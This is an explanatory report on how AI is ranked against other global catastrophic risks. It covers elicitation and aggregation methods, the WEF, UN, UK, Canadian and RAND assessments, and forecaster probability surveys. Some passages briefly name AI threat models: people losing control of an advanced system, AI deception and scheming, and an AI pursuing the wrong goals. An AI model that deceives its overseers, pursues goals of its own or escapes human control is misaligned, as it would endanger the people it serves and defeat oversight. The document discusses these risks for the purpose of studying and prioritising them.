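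Some evidence also supports letting groups agree on an answer, which Delphi and IDEA avoid. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), 500 people worked in chatrooms of four to agree on answers to general-knowledge questions. The agreed answers had about 39% less error than the averages of the same people's first guesses. Groups did best when they broke the problem into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, a group might compare it to a building of 100 storeys at 3.5 metres each. In a second experiment, groups told to work this way were more accurate than groups told to combine their guesses.

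Consensus can also mislead, because people drift towards common answers. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the danger that a group with a shared bias will look united around a figure far from the truth. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the starting guesses explain part of the conflict between studies. Letting some people sway the rest tends to help when a few wild guesses distort the average, but tends to hurt when the guesses already cluster evenly.

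On balance, the evidence favours having experts answer privately, exchange reasons and facts, and then answer privately again. If time allows, the group should also split hard questions into smaller ones. But all these researchers tested people on questions whose answers could be checked. Nobody can run the same test on a ranking of catastrophes that have not happened, so a careful procedure gives us much more reason to prefer a ranking over a less careful one than to believe it is correct.

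### Four scoring rules, four winners

After the discussion somebody has to turn opinions into scores. Four rules are common.

- Tally of first choices: score = number of experts who put the risk first.
- Mean severity: score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n, where s₁ is the first expert's severity rating and n is the number of experts.
- Likelihood times impact: expected harm = p × L, where p is the probability of the event and L is the loss if it happens.
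- Importance, tractability and neglectedness: good done per extra unit of resources = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources).

The middle terms of the last formula cancel, leaving the good done by one more unit of resources. Importance is the value of solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem solved when resources rise by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one extra unit, so $1 million is a larger increase where little money is being spent.

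The risks and all the figures in this table are invented. Twenty imaginary experts named their first choice and rated how severe each event would be from 1 to 7.

| Invented risk | First choices | Mean severity | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Ten-year budget | Harm removed by 1% more money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cyberattack | 8 | 3.0 | 50% | 2,000 | $500m | 0.5% |
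| Pandemic | 5 | 6.0 | 10% | 500,000 | $2,000m | 0.4% |
| Extreme heat | 4 | 4.0 | 90% | 20,000 | $100m | 0.5% |
| AI accident | 3 | 6.5 | 1% | 1,000,000 | $50m | 0.1% |

Take extreme heat. Its expected toll is 90% of 20,000, or 18,000 deaths, so solving 1% of the problem saves 180 lives. An extra $1 million raises the budget by 1%, which removes 0.5% of the harm and saves 90 lives. The same sums for the other risks give these results:

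| Invented risk | First choices | Mean severity | Expected deaths | Lives saved per extra $1m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital cyberattack | 8 (1st) | 3.0 (4th) | 1,000 (4th) | 1 (4th) |
| Pandemic | 5 (2nd) | 6.0 (2nd) | 50,000 (1st) | 10 (3rd) |
| Extreme heat | 4 (3rd) | 4.0 (3rd) | 18,000 (2nd) | 90 (1st) |
| AI accident | 3 (4th) | 6.5 (1st) | 10,000 (3rd) | 20 (2nd) |

Every risk comes first under one of the rules, although the experts' opinions are the same throughout.

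The cyberattack wins the tally with 8 votes out of 20 but comes last on every other measure. Those eight experts may have voted for it because hackers had just shut down a hospital, or because they work on computer security. A tally ignores second choices, so it is a poor measure of danger, but it is a reasonable way to choose a topic for a meeting that needs keen participants.

Ranking by mean severity suits people who plan for the worst case or don't trust anyone's probabilities. It puts the AI accident first because it leaves out the 99% chance that the accident won't happen. The World Economic Forum's severity ranking has the same limitation.

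Likelihood times impact is the natural rule for anyone who has to prepare for many risks at once, such as an insurer or an emergency planner. It measures the size of a problem, but it doesn't measure whether another dollar would help, which is what a funder wants to know.

The three-factor rule answers the funder's question, but it needs figures that people rarely have. In the example, tractability for the AI accident is 0.1%. If the true value were 0.5%, an extra $1 million would save 100 lives and the AI accident would rank above extreme heat. An error of that size would not be surprising for a new kind of risk. The rule also describes only the next small increase in resources, so a government can't use it to divide a whole budget.

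### When importance and tractability pull apart

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) shows how far tractability can reorder a list. It asked researchers to rate up to 105 areas of technical work on making AI reliable and secure. Respondents rated importance by how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by saying whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get each area's "promise" score.

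Respondents gave the same average importance, 4.75, to testing models for deception, scheming and similar behaviour as they did to hardening access controls and interfaces so that intruders can't easily reach the model. Testing scored 4.25 for tractability, while access control scored only 2.75. Multiplying importance by tractability gave testing 20.19, which placed it third overall, and gave access control about 13.1, well short of the top 15. Low tractability also lowered the ranking of several other kinds of security work, including protecting the supply chain and keeping model weights safe.

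Security can still be a good investment. Respondents apparently thought $10 million would buy useful tests but would not go far towards a secure data centre. A charity with $10 million and a government with $1 billion should therefore draw different conclusions from the same answers. O'Brien and colleagues list the neglected security work separately, as a job for larger and longer programmes.

The survey has no separate score for neglectedness, but the tractability question covers some of it, because what an extra $10 million would achieve depends on both how hard the problem is and how much money it already has. Multiplying the scores is harder to justify. A respondent who strongly agrees scores 5 and one who disagrees scores 2, but nobody has shown that the first sees two and a half times as much potential.

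The sample was also small, with only 53 of the 515 invited researchers taking part. Most rated a handful of areas, so many averages rest on three or four answers. If one of the four people who rated the tractability of deception testing had scored it one point lower, deception testing would have dropped from third to fifth. Two of the top 15 areas also fall below the survey's own tractability cut-off of 4. The broad pattern, in which tests look more tractable than security, deserves more trust than any area's exact rank.

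### One number from four experts

Experts often disagree about a probability by a factor of a hundred or more. When they do, how an organiser combines their answers matters as much as the answers themselves. Suppose four experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%.

The mean is (0.1 + 1 + 5 + 30) ÷ 4, or 9.0%. The median of an even number of answers is halfway between the middle two, here 3%. Calculating the geometric mean of odds starts with converting each probability p to odds, which are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The formula o = p ÷ (1 − p) gives odds of about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. The fourth root of their product is 0.0219, which p = o ÷ (1 + o) converts back to a probability of about 2.1%.

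The same four answers can therefore support a headline figure of 9% or 2%. The mean, 9%, is right for someone who thinks one of the four experts has the correct figure but has no idea which. It depends heavily on the highest answer, though, and would fall to 2.0% without the expert who said 30%. Caution belongs in the decision about what to do. Some people prefer the mean because it gives alarming answers more weight, but an organiser who chooses it for that reason counts caution twice, once in the estimate and again in the decision.

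The median is the safest choice when some answers may be typing errors, misunderstandings or attempts to sway the result. Rowe and Wright suggest it, or a mean that leaves out the extremes, for this reason. But the median ignores how extreme an answer is. A median of 3% would stay the same whether the most worried expert said 6% or 96%, so if that expert knows something the others don't, the information is lost.

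The geometric mean of odds makes sense when experts hold different pieces of evidence and tend to be wrong by multiples, so that the gap between 0.1% and 1% matters as much as the gap between 1% and about 9%. But it is very sensitive to low answers. If the least worried expert had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the result would drop from 2.1% to 0.7%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly move. A single answer of zero would make the result zero. Organisers should therefore use it only with people who can tell one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand, and should publish the individual answers whichever method they choose.

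### Scoring something that has never happened

Analysts can estimate flood risk by counting past floods, but AI has never caused a global catastrophe, and that absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If a disaster had a 45% chance of happening every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of going five years without one. Over fifty years, an annual chance of about 6% would give the same odds. For AI, the record is even weaker evidence, because the systems of five years ago were much less capable and their safety is a poor guide to that of future systems.

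Rare risks can also have fat tails, which means that a few enormous events do most of the damage. If 99 accidents out of 100 kill 100 people each and the other one kills a million, the true average is about 10,100 deaths per accident. But someone with an accurate record of 30 accidents has a 74% chance of having seen only the smaller kind, and will probably report an average of 100. That estimate is too low by a factor of about 100. Experts can try to correct for this by imagining the missing event, but then they are relying on opinion again, with all its problems.

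The time horizon also changes the order. A danger with a steady 1% annual chance has about a 10% chance of happening within ten years and a 63% chance within a century, so a common flood ranks well above it over two years but may not over a century. The annual chance for AI is unlikely to be steady, so simple arithmetic can't convert a ten-year estimate into a two-year one. Short horizons also penalise solutions that take longer to work, as O'Brien and colleagues admit about their own two-year limit.

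Organizers also have to decide whom to ask. O'Brien and colleagues mostly invited people who had published on the areas in the survey, and 84% of those who gave their background worked in machine learning or computing. They know the subject well, but people who spend their careers on a problem may think it unusually important, and because the survey was anonymous, no one could check whether these respondents did. Asking specialists to recommend one another doesn't solve this. In the reef study, participants named 85 men and 37 women as experts, although the men who took part were on average less accurate and more overconfident than the women. Rowe and Wright advise choosing people with different kinds of knowledge. For AI, that would mean including specialists in epidemics, war and power grids, who know how disasters unfold even if they have never trained a model.

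Many organisations deal with this uncertainty by placing each risk in a box on a grid of likelihood against impact. A grid is easy to read and doesn't imply much precision, but wide boxes can hide large differences between risks and even reverse their order. Suppose one box covers likelihoods of 5–25% and tolls of 100–1,000 deaths. A risk with a 24% chance of killing 900 people has an expected toll of 216 deaths. A risk with a 6% chance of killing 110 people falls in the same box, although its expected toll is only about 7. A third risk, with a 4% chance of killing 900 people, falls in a lower-likelihood box, although its expected toll of 36 is about five times that of the second.

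Some organisations make this worse by numbering the levels and multiplying them. If each level stands for a tenfold increase, a risk at level 1 for likelihood and level 5 for impact has the same expected harm as a risk at level 3 for both. Multiplying the levels scores the first risk 5 and the second 9, while adding them correctly gives both a 6. The mistake always ranks middling risks too high compared with rare and terrible ones, which many people think include AI.

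The top row of a grid is also a problem because it usually has no upper limit, so an event that kills 10,000 people and one that kills 100 million can both fall in it. Asking experts how likely each level of harm is, and showing all the answers, partly solves this. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* plots 24 AI risks as single points for severity and likelihood, but readers can also look up the probabilities experts gave for each of five severity levels. This lets readers see a small chance of the worst level, which would be hidden in the average that a single point shows.

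## Where does AI stand in general surveys and registers of global risk?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, the best-known ranking that compares AI with war, pandemics and climate change, gives AI three very different positions. Of the survey's 33 risks, "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 8th for likelihood of causing a crisis in 2026, 30th for severity over the next two years and 5th for severity over the next ten.

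### One survey, three ranks

The World Economic Forum surveyed people in its own network between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302 after removing duplicates and any completed in under two minutes. The respondents are not a random sample of the world's population or of its experts. The Forum counts every response equally, so fields and regions with more respondents have more influence on the result.

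The first question asked each person to pick the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". Geoeconomic confrontation, meaning the use of trade, sanctions and investment rules as weapons, came first with 18%. State-based armed conflict, which includes civil wars as well as wars between countries, came second with 14%. AI got 4%, or about 50 votes. The risks in 9th and 10th place got 3% each and the 23 below them got 2% or less, so AI could have dropped out of the top ten if a dozen or so people had chosen differently.

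In the second question, the Forum asked people to rate the likely severity of each risk's impact from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and it averaged the scores. Only 1,105 people answered this part, including anyone who rated just one risk over one period, so the averages for different risks don't all come from the same people.

A risk can do well in the vote but badly in the severity ratings because a few people's votes can raise its rank, while its average severity depends on everyone's ratings. Suppose 1,000 people answer both questions. Forty of them expect an AI crisis, vote for AI and rate its severity 7, while the other 960 vote for other risks and rate AI 3. AI then gets 4% of the vote and an average severity of 3.16. A risk that everyone rates 4 would rank above AI on severity even if nobody voted for it.

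Only the time horizon differs between the list that ranks AI 30th and the one that ranks it 5th. Respondents expected AI's effects to get much worse over the decade, and its severity score rose more than most. The World Economic Forum points out that AI climbs more places between the two lists than any other risk. It climbs 25, but biodiversity loss climbs 24, from 26th to 2nd, and had the largest increase in severity score. A risk's rank also depends on how the scores of other risks change. Geoeconomic confrontation, the only risk that respondents expected to become less severe, falls from 1st to 19th over the longer period.

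### Why so low over two years?

The World Economic Forum suggests two possible explanations for AI's 30th place. Respondents may see AI's harms as still fairly distant, or they may count them under other, more current risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation.

The first reading fits the data better. If respondents were counting AI's harms as misinformation, they would presumably do so over ten years as well. Misinformation does stay near the top of the ten-year ranking, in 4th place, but AI is right behind it in 5th. Answers to another question also suggest that respondents weren't expecting much trouble soon. 32% chose "calm" or "stable" for the technological outlook over the next two years, which was optimistic by the standards of this survey, but only 18% did for the next ten years.

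The second reading still matters for anyone who wants to know how worried people are about AI in total. The votes on the 2026 question put limits on how much the separate entries for misinformation and cyber insecurity lower AI's rank. Each respondent had one vote, so the shares can be added. Misinformation got 7%, AI 4% and cyber insecurity 3%. If every vote for the other two was really about AI, AI would have 14% and tie with armed conflict for second place. If none was, AI would stay 8th. The severity scores cannot be added this way because they are averages.

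"Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which covers technologies such as quantum computing, is also a separate entry. It ranked last for the next two years and 25th for the next ten, so concern about AI doesn't seem to be part of a general fear of new technology.

Technology has become more prominent over a longer period. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026), the 2022 edition had one technological risk in its top ten for the next decade, "adverse tech advances", at 8th. The 2026 edition has three: misinformation, AI and, at 8th, cyber insecurity. Some of this is a change of opinion, but the entries have also changed. "Adverse tech advances" was a broader category than AI, so comparing the two lists doesn't directly show how AI's ranking has changed since 2022.

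The Forum's respondents answered before the end of September 2025, so their answers don't reflect anything AI systems did in 2026. The next edition will be a better guide to whether they still think of AI as a problem for later.

### The UN asks whether anyone is ready

The United Nations runs a similar survey that also asks whether international institutions could cope with the risks. Its *UN Global risk report 2024* (2025) uses answers that 1,111 people gave between February and May 2024. They included 83 official representatives of member states, along with risk specialists, academics, campaigners, business people and UN staff. Nearly half lived in Europe or North America. The UN ran the survey with a risk institute in Singapore supported by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, which also pays for the largest poll of public attitudes to risk.

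Researchers built the UN's list by reviewing more than 40 existing risk reports. They found over 100 candidates, which they and UN officials cut to 28. This is a sensible way to avoid omissions, but it means the list is partly based on earlier ones.

Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and how severe the harm would be, both from 1 to 7. The United Nations combined the ratings into an "importance" score, apparently by multiplying them, which would make 49 the maximum. Inaction on climate change came first with 37.2. AI and frontier technologies came 17th with 31.0, between weapons of mass destruction and the spread of armed groups and other non-state actors.

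Scores in the middle of this list are so close that two more points would have lifted AI from 17th to 10th. The UN also awkwardly puts AI under one heading with other frontier technologies, which the Forum's respondents rated very differently from AI. The UN's definition of the harm from AI includes "misinformation issues", but misinformation has its own entry, which came 3rd, so a respondent who followed the definitions closely would have counted AI-generated propaganda twice.

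Respondents also said when they expected each risk to do serious harm. For AI, 42% chose the next one to seven years, the highest share of any risk for that period. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) headlined its summary *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. AI's top ranking for those years reflects when respondents expected serious harm to begin, not how important they considered the risk, so the headline is easy to misread. Misinformation had little chance of ranking first for that period because 84% of respondents said it was already happening.

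Respondents also rated the readiness of multilateral institutions to detect each risk before it becomes a serious threat, make it less likely and limit the damage. Each person assessed only five of the 28 risks, chosen at random, so each risk received at most about 200 assessments on average. AI scored 4.1 out of 7 overall, against an average of 4.3 for all risks. Almost all of that gap comes from detection, where AI scored 4.2 and the average was 4.7. Respondents thought institutions were about as able to reduce AI risks as other risks, but less able to detect them early. If they are right, the obvious remedy is better monitoring and assessment, which costs less and provokes less opposition than new powers to impose restrictions.

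The United Nations then picked out 11 risks that combined high importance with low readiness and called them "Global Vulnerabilities". The list includes AI, even though it wasn't among the risks the UN's respondents feared most. It leaves out large-scale war, which ranked seven places higher than AI for importance.

On 15 September 2026 the UN published the second edition of its global risk survey, based on 1,300 people in 155 countries. Its main findings include a sharp rise in concern about AI, frontier technologies and the power they concentrate. Climate inaction remained the most important risk, and fear of war grew most. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) ranks the 28 risks by readiness, with AI 24th, cybersecurity breakdown 26th and geoengineering disasters 27th. AI tied with two other risks for 21st in the first survey, so it has slipped slightly,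 though a change of a few places may mean nothing with groups of this size.

The regional results changed more. In 2024, AI was in the top ten for importance in parts of Asia and in North Africa, but not in Europe or North America. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News article republished by allAfrica, reports that AI had entered the top ten in both regions by 2026. Biological threats and pandemics dropped out of the top ten in every region. The UN warns that environmental risks that fell in the ranking may have become less visible but not less dangerous, and the same could be true of pandemics.

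### National registers need an event to plan for

Governments use risk registers to work out how many generators, vaccines and engineers they may need. This requires scenarios with a defined starting point, location and casualties. AI fits this format badly, so the British government has divided it among several documents.

The *National Risk Register* covers acute risks, meaning events that could require an emergency response. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), by BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, names a pandemic and the failure of water supplies as the most severe risks in the July 2026 edition. Officials gave both a high likelihood and a potentially catastrophic impact. The government added seven risks to that edition, including interference in British democracy and several kinds of cyberattack. In Defence Online's (2026) account of the update, AI is relevant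 because it makes cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. Readers who look only for an entry called "AI" will therefore underestimate its importance to the register.

The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), the first British assessment of medium- and long-term risks, covers 26 of them. AI has its own entry under technology and cybersecurity, alongside entries on changing cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. Here too, some concerns about AI appear under other names.

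The scenario that most alarms some AI researchers, in which people lose control of an advanced system, is mainly covered outside these two documents. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include it. In his reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Dan Jarvis did not promise to include it. He said loss of control was in a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, alongside risks to security, defence, the economy and society.

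Keeping loss of control in a separate document has some merit. The science department knows more about AI than emergency planners do, and a scenario that nobody can describe in detail would be of little use to a local fire service. The drawback is that nobody has to compare loss of control with a pandemic or a power cut, as officials must do when they defend the likelihood and impact scores in the main register. Its absence from that register is not evidence that the government considers it minor.

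Canada divides the work in a similar way. Its *National Risk Profile* has focused on disasters such as earthquakes, wildfires and floods. AI appears in *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), a report by the government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, on 35 events and trends that could disrupt Canadian society. Uncontrolled AI ranked among the top ten for combined likelihood and impact. Foresight staff can include a danger that has no casualty estimate, which emergency planners usually can't do, so a country's two lists may differ without any disagreement among its officials.

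### Comparing AI with asteroids

In 2022 the United States Congress passed a law requiring the government to assess global catastrophic risks. The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers six threats: asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. Its threshold is far higher than that of the surveys, since it focuses on events that could seriously set back or destroy human civilisation.

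RAND asked the same questions about each threat, including how likely it was, what its effects would be and how the risk might change over the next decade. This is much closer to a like-for-like comparison than a survey in which respondents decide for themselves what "severe" means, but it still has limits. Craters and layers of volcanic ash give geologists a rough idea of how often the natural disasters happen. AI has no such record, and RAND largely described it as something that could amplify other catastrophes, including nuclear war and pandemics, or destabilise the institutions that would have to deal with them.

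For that reason, RAND's assessment does not yield a ranking. Placing AI above supervolcanoes, for example, would mean comparing an eruption frequency estimated from the geological record with a judgement about systems that nobody has built yet. The assessment is more useful for showing which threats people can influence. Human decisions largely determine the danger from nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI, whereas nobody can prevent a supervolcano from erupting. The assessment dates from 2024, when AI systems were much less capable.

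The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first nuclear weapons, combines global risks into one number. Every year its Science and Security Board sets the Doomsday Clock, where midnight stands for global catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The accompanying statement discusses AI together with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats.

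The Doomsday Clock doesn't rank these dangers or show how much of its four-second move toward midnight was due to AI. The board doesn't use a formula to set the time, and a second doesn't correspond to a fixed probability or number of deaths. The clock is good at getting people's attention, but as evidence of AI's priority, it shows only that a panel originally concerned with nuclear war now thinks AI belongs in the same statement.

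### What the public is asked

The World Risk Poll surveys the public, whereas almost all the rankings discussed so far come from specialists, officials or executives. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026) reports that the polling company Gallup conducted 143,459 interviews in 140 countries and territories during 2025, in more than 130 languages. In many countries, interviewers start at a chosen address, walk to every third household and use a computer to pick which family member to question.

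This gives the poll a much better claim to represent people than the other surveys. Gallup also weights the global results by population, so a thousand respondents in India count for more than a thousand in Iceland. But the poll has weak points, some of them in places that matter for AI. In China, Gallup used volunteers from commercial internet panels. Across northern and western Europe, the typical response rate was 3%, compared with 72% in eastern Africa. People who agree to a telephone survey may differ from the other 97% in ways that weighting can't fix.

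The main difficulty is the question, which has respondents say in their own words what the greatest source of risk to their safety is in their daily life. Somebody who crosses a dangerous road every morning will probably mention the road, even if they also believe that AI may end civilisation. The answer shows what people fear today, and a low place for AI would be very weak evidence of how they would vote on AI policy.

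Earlier editions included a direct question about AI. In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, 39% of people expected AI mostly to help their country over the next 20 years, and 28% expected it mostly to do harm. These answers can't be used to rank AI among global risks, because nobody asked respondents whether they would rather be protected from AI or from another risk, such as floods.

### Where the differences come from

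The table sets the results side by side. "Place" means a position in a ranking where there is one.

| Source | Who judged | Question | Horizon | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | 1,302 people in its network | Likeliest global crisis | 2026 | 8th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum | 1,105 of the same people | Severity | Two years | 30th of 33 |
| World Economic Forum | 1,105 of the same people | Severity | Ten years | 5th of 33 |
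| United Nations, first survey | 1,111 officials, specialists and others | Likelihood and severity | To 2050 | 17th of 28 |
| United Nations, second survey | 1,300 officials, specialists and others | Readiness of international institutions | Present | 24th of 28, where 28th is least ready |
| UK *National Risk Register* | Officials, with outside challenge | Likelihood and impact of emergencies | Two years for malicious risks | Mainly a factor in other risks |
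| UK government, chronic risks | Officials | Long-running challenges | Medium to long term | One of 26 entries |
| Policy Horizons Canada | Foresight staff and people they consulted | Likelihood and impact of disruptions | Varies | In the top ten of 35 |
| RAND | Researchers | Threats to civilisation | Next decade | One of six, unranked |
| *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* | Expert board | Closeness to catastrophe | None stated | Part of one overall judgement |
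| Lloyd’s Register Foundation | 143,459 members of the public | Greatest risk in daily life | Present | No fixed list to rank |

The three World Economic Forum results come from the same group of people, surveyed in the same six weeks, so the gap between 5th and 30th place is entirely due to differences in the questions. Similarly, the British documents place AI differently because they serve different purposes.

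The gap between the Forum's 5th place and the UN's 17th is harder to explain. The UN ran its survey in early 2024 and the Forum in late 2025. The UN survey also includes likelihood in its score, covers a longer horizon, and combines AI with technologies that the Forum's respondents rated much lower. Any of these differences could account for several places in the ranking. Business leaders and campaigners may also see AI differently, but the two surveys differ in too many other ways to show whether they do.

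Comparing people who answered the same question at the same time gives better evidence of real disagreement. In the UN's first survey, respondents in some regions put AI in their top ten risks, but those in Europe and North America did not. Since the wording and date were the same, the groups most likely held different views, although the North African and western Asian group had only 71 people and could have been unrepresentative. Some of that disagreement had disappeared by the second survey.

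People in the Forum's network also seem to disagree, mostly about timing. About 50 of them thought AI was the most likely source of a global crisis in 2026, but their colleagues as a group expected 29 other risks to do more damage by 2028.

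## What probabilities do forecasters and AI experts give?

A survey can rank AI 5th or 30th among global risks without estimating the probability of a disaster. Two studies published in 2026 collected probability estimates. In one, the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 if the technology advances rapidly. In the other, specialists in AI risk gave each of 18 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The second group may well be more worried, but the second study also counts events hundreds of times smaller as catastrophes.

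### The odds if AI progress is slow or rapid

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that includes 339 chosen experts who make forecasts every month. It also includes about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public.

In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about two possible futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years:

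| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the difference is more than twelvefold, though both probabilities are small.

Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as one person in ten. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. This argument depends on the early disasters being small enough to survive and on governments acting before a larger one.

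Neither row of the table gives the experts' overall estimate of the risk, because that also depends on how likely they think each future is. A forecaster who held the median views and thought the two futures equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. The figures that LEAP's organisers published in 2025, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, look like these probabilities but can't be used to combine the two rows. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the question asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. A panellist could answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that everybody will choose it, or because they are sure that about a quarter of the panel will. Only the first panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance.

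### AI's share of the total risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The median expert gave this a 15% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute then calculated the share of the risk that each expert attributed to AI by dividing their probability for AI by their probability for all causes. The median share was about 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

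With rapid progress, dividing the two medians gives the same result, since 10 ÷ 15 is 67%. This is partly luck. Three invented experts can have the same two medians and a different median share:

| Invented expert | Catastrophe from AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| C | 12% | 15% | 80% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **15%** | **50%** |

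Dividing the medians would again give 67%, but that figure combines B's estimate for AI with C's estimate for all dangers, and none of the three believes it. The institute's method keeps each person's two answers together, so it better shows a typical expert's view of AI's share. Subtracting 10% from 15% can also combine different people's answers, so it does not show that the median expert puts all other dangers at 5%.

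Panellists who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. Some of this disagreement may only be about classification. An expert who attributes a war to AI just because both armies used it will report a high share even if AI added little to the danger.

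### Smaller disasters and slower damage

Forecasters consider smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster says 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters give a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, but these figures are rough because the medians may come from different people.

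Fifty deaths is a low threshold, fewer than in many airliner crashes. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. Although superforecasters have a reputation as the sceptics on AI risk, they gave this event a higher probability than the experts did.

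The panel also forecast nonfatal harms. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that by 2040 at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert and superforecaster expect little change. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The corresponding forecasts for 2026 are $25 billion and $31 billion, so the FBI's next annual figures will be early evidence of how accurate the panel's forecasts of harm are.

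### Twenty-four risks over five years

The second study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), compares AI risks only with one another, not with other risks such as war or climate change. It surveyed 272 people from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over repeated rounds. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the work. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for it and reviewed the design but did not influence the analysis.

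The researchers recruited participants by emailing people in their database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a self-nomination form and using professional networks. Everyone needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications or similar contributions. The researchers could track responses only from the emails and nominations. Of the 826 people they invited that way, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

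In September 2025 participants gave their first answers and could add their reasons. In October, and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's answers along with the anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds. They rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

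For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | People | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
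| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit anywhere on this scale. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. They also admit that the columns may not match, since permanent authoritarian rule might belong more with 100 million deaths than with one million.

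Mean severity is the average level, weighted by the points. Someone who gives the five levels 10, 10, 25, 35 and 20 points has a mean of 3.45, close to the panel's result for the worst risks. "Business as usual" meant that governments and organisations would carry on as they are and add no new protections against AI. These five risks then had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigation |
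|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through misuse, an accident or an AI pursuing the wrong goals. It overlaps with the weapons and cyberattacks category. The order of the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, runs from 15.1% to 27.5%.

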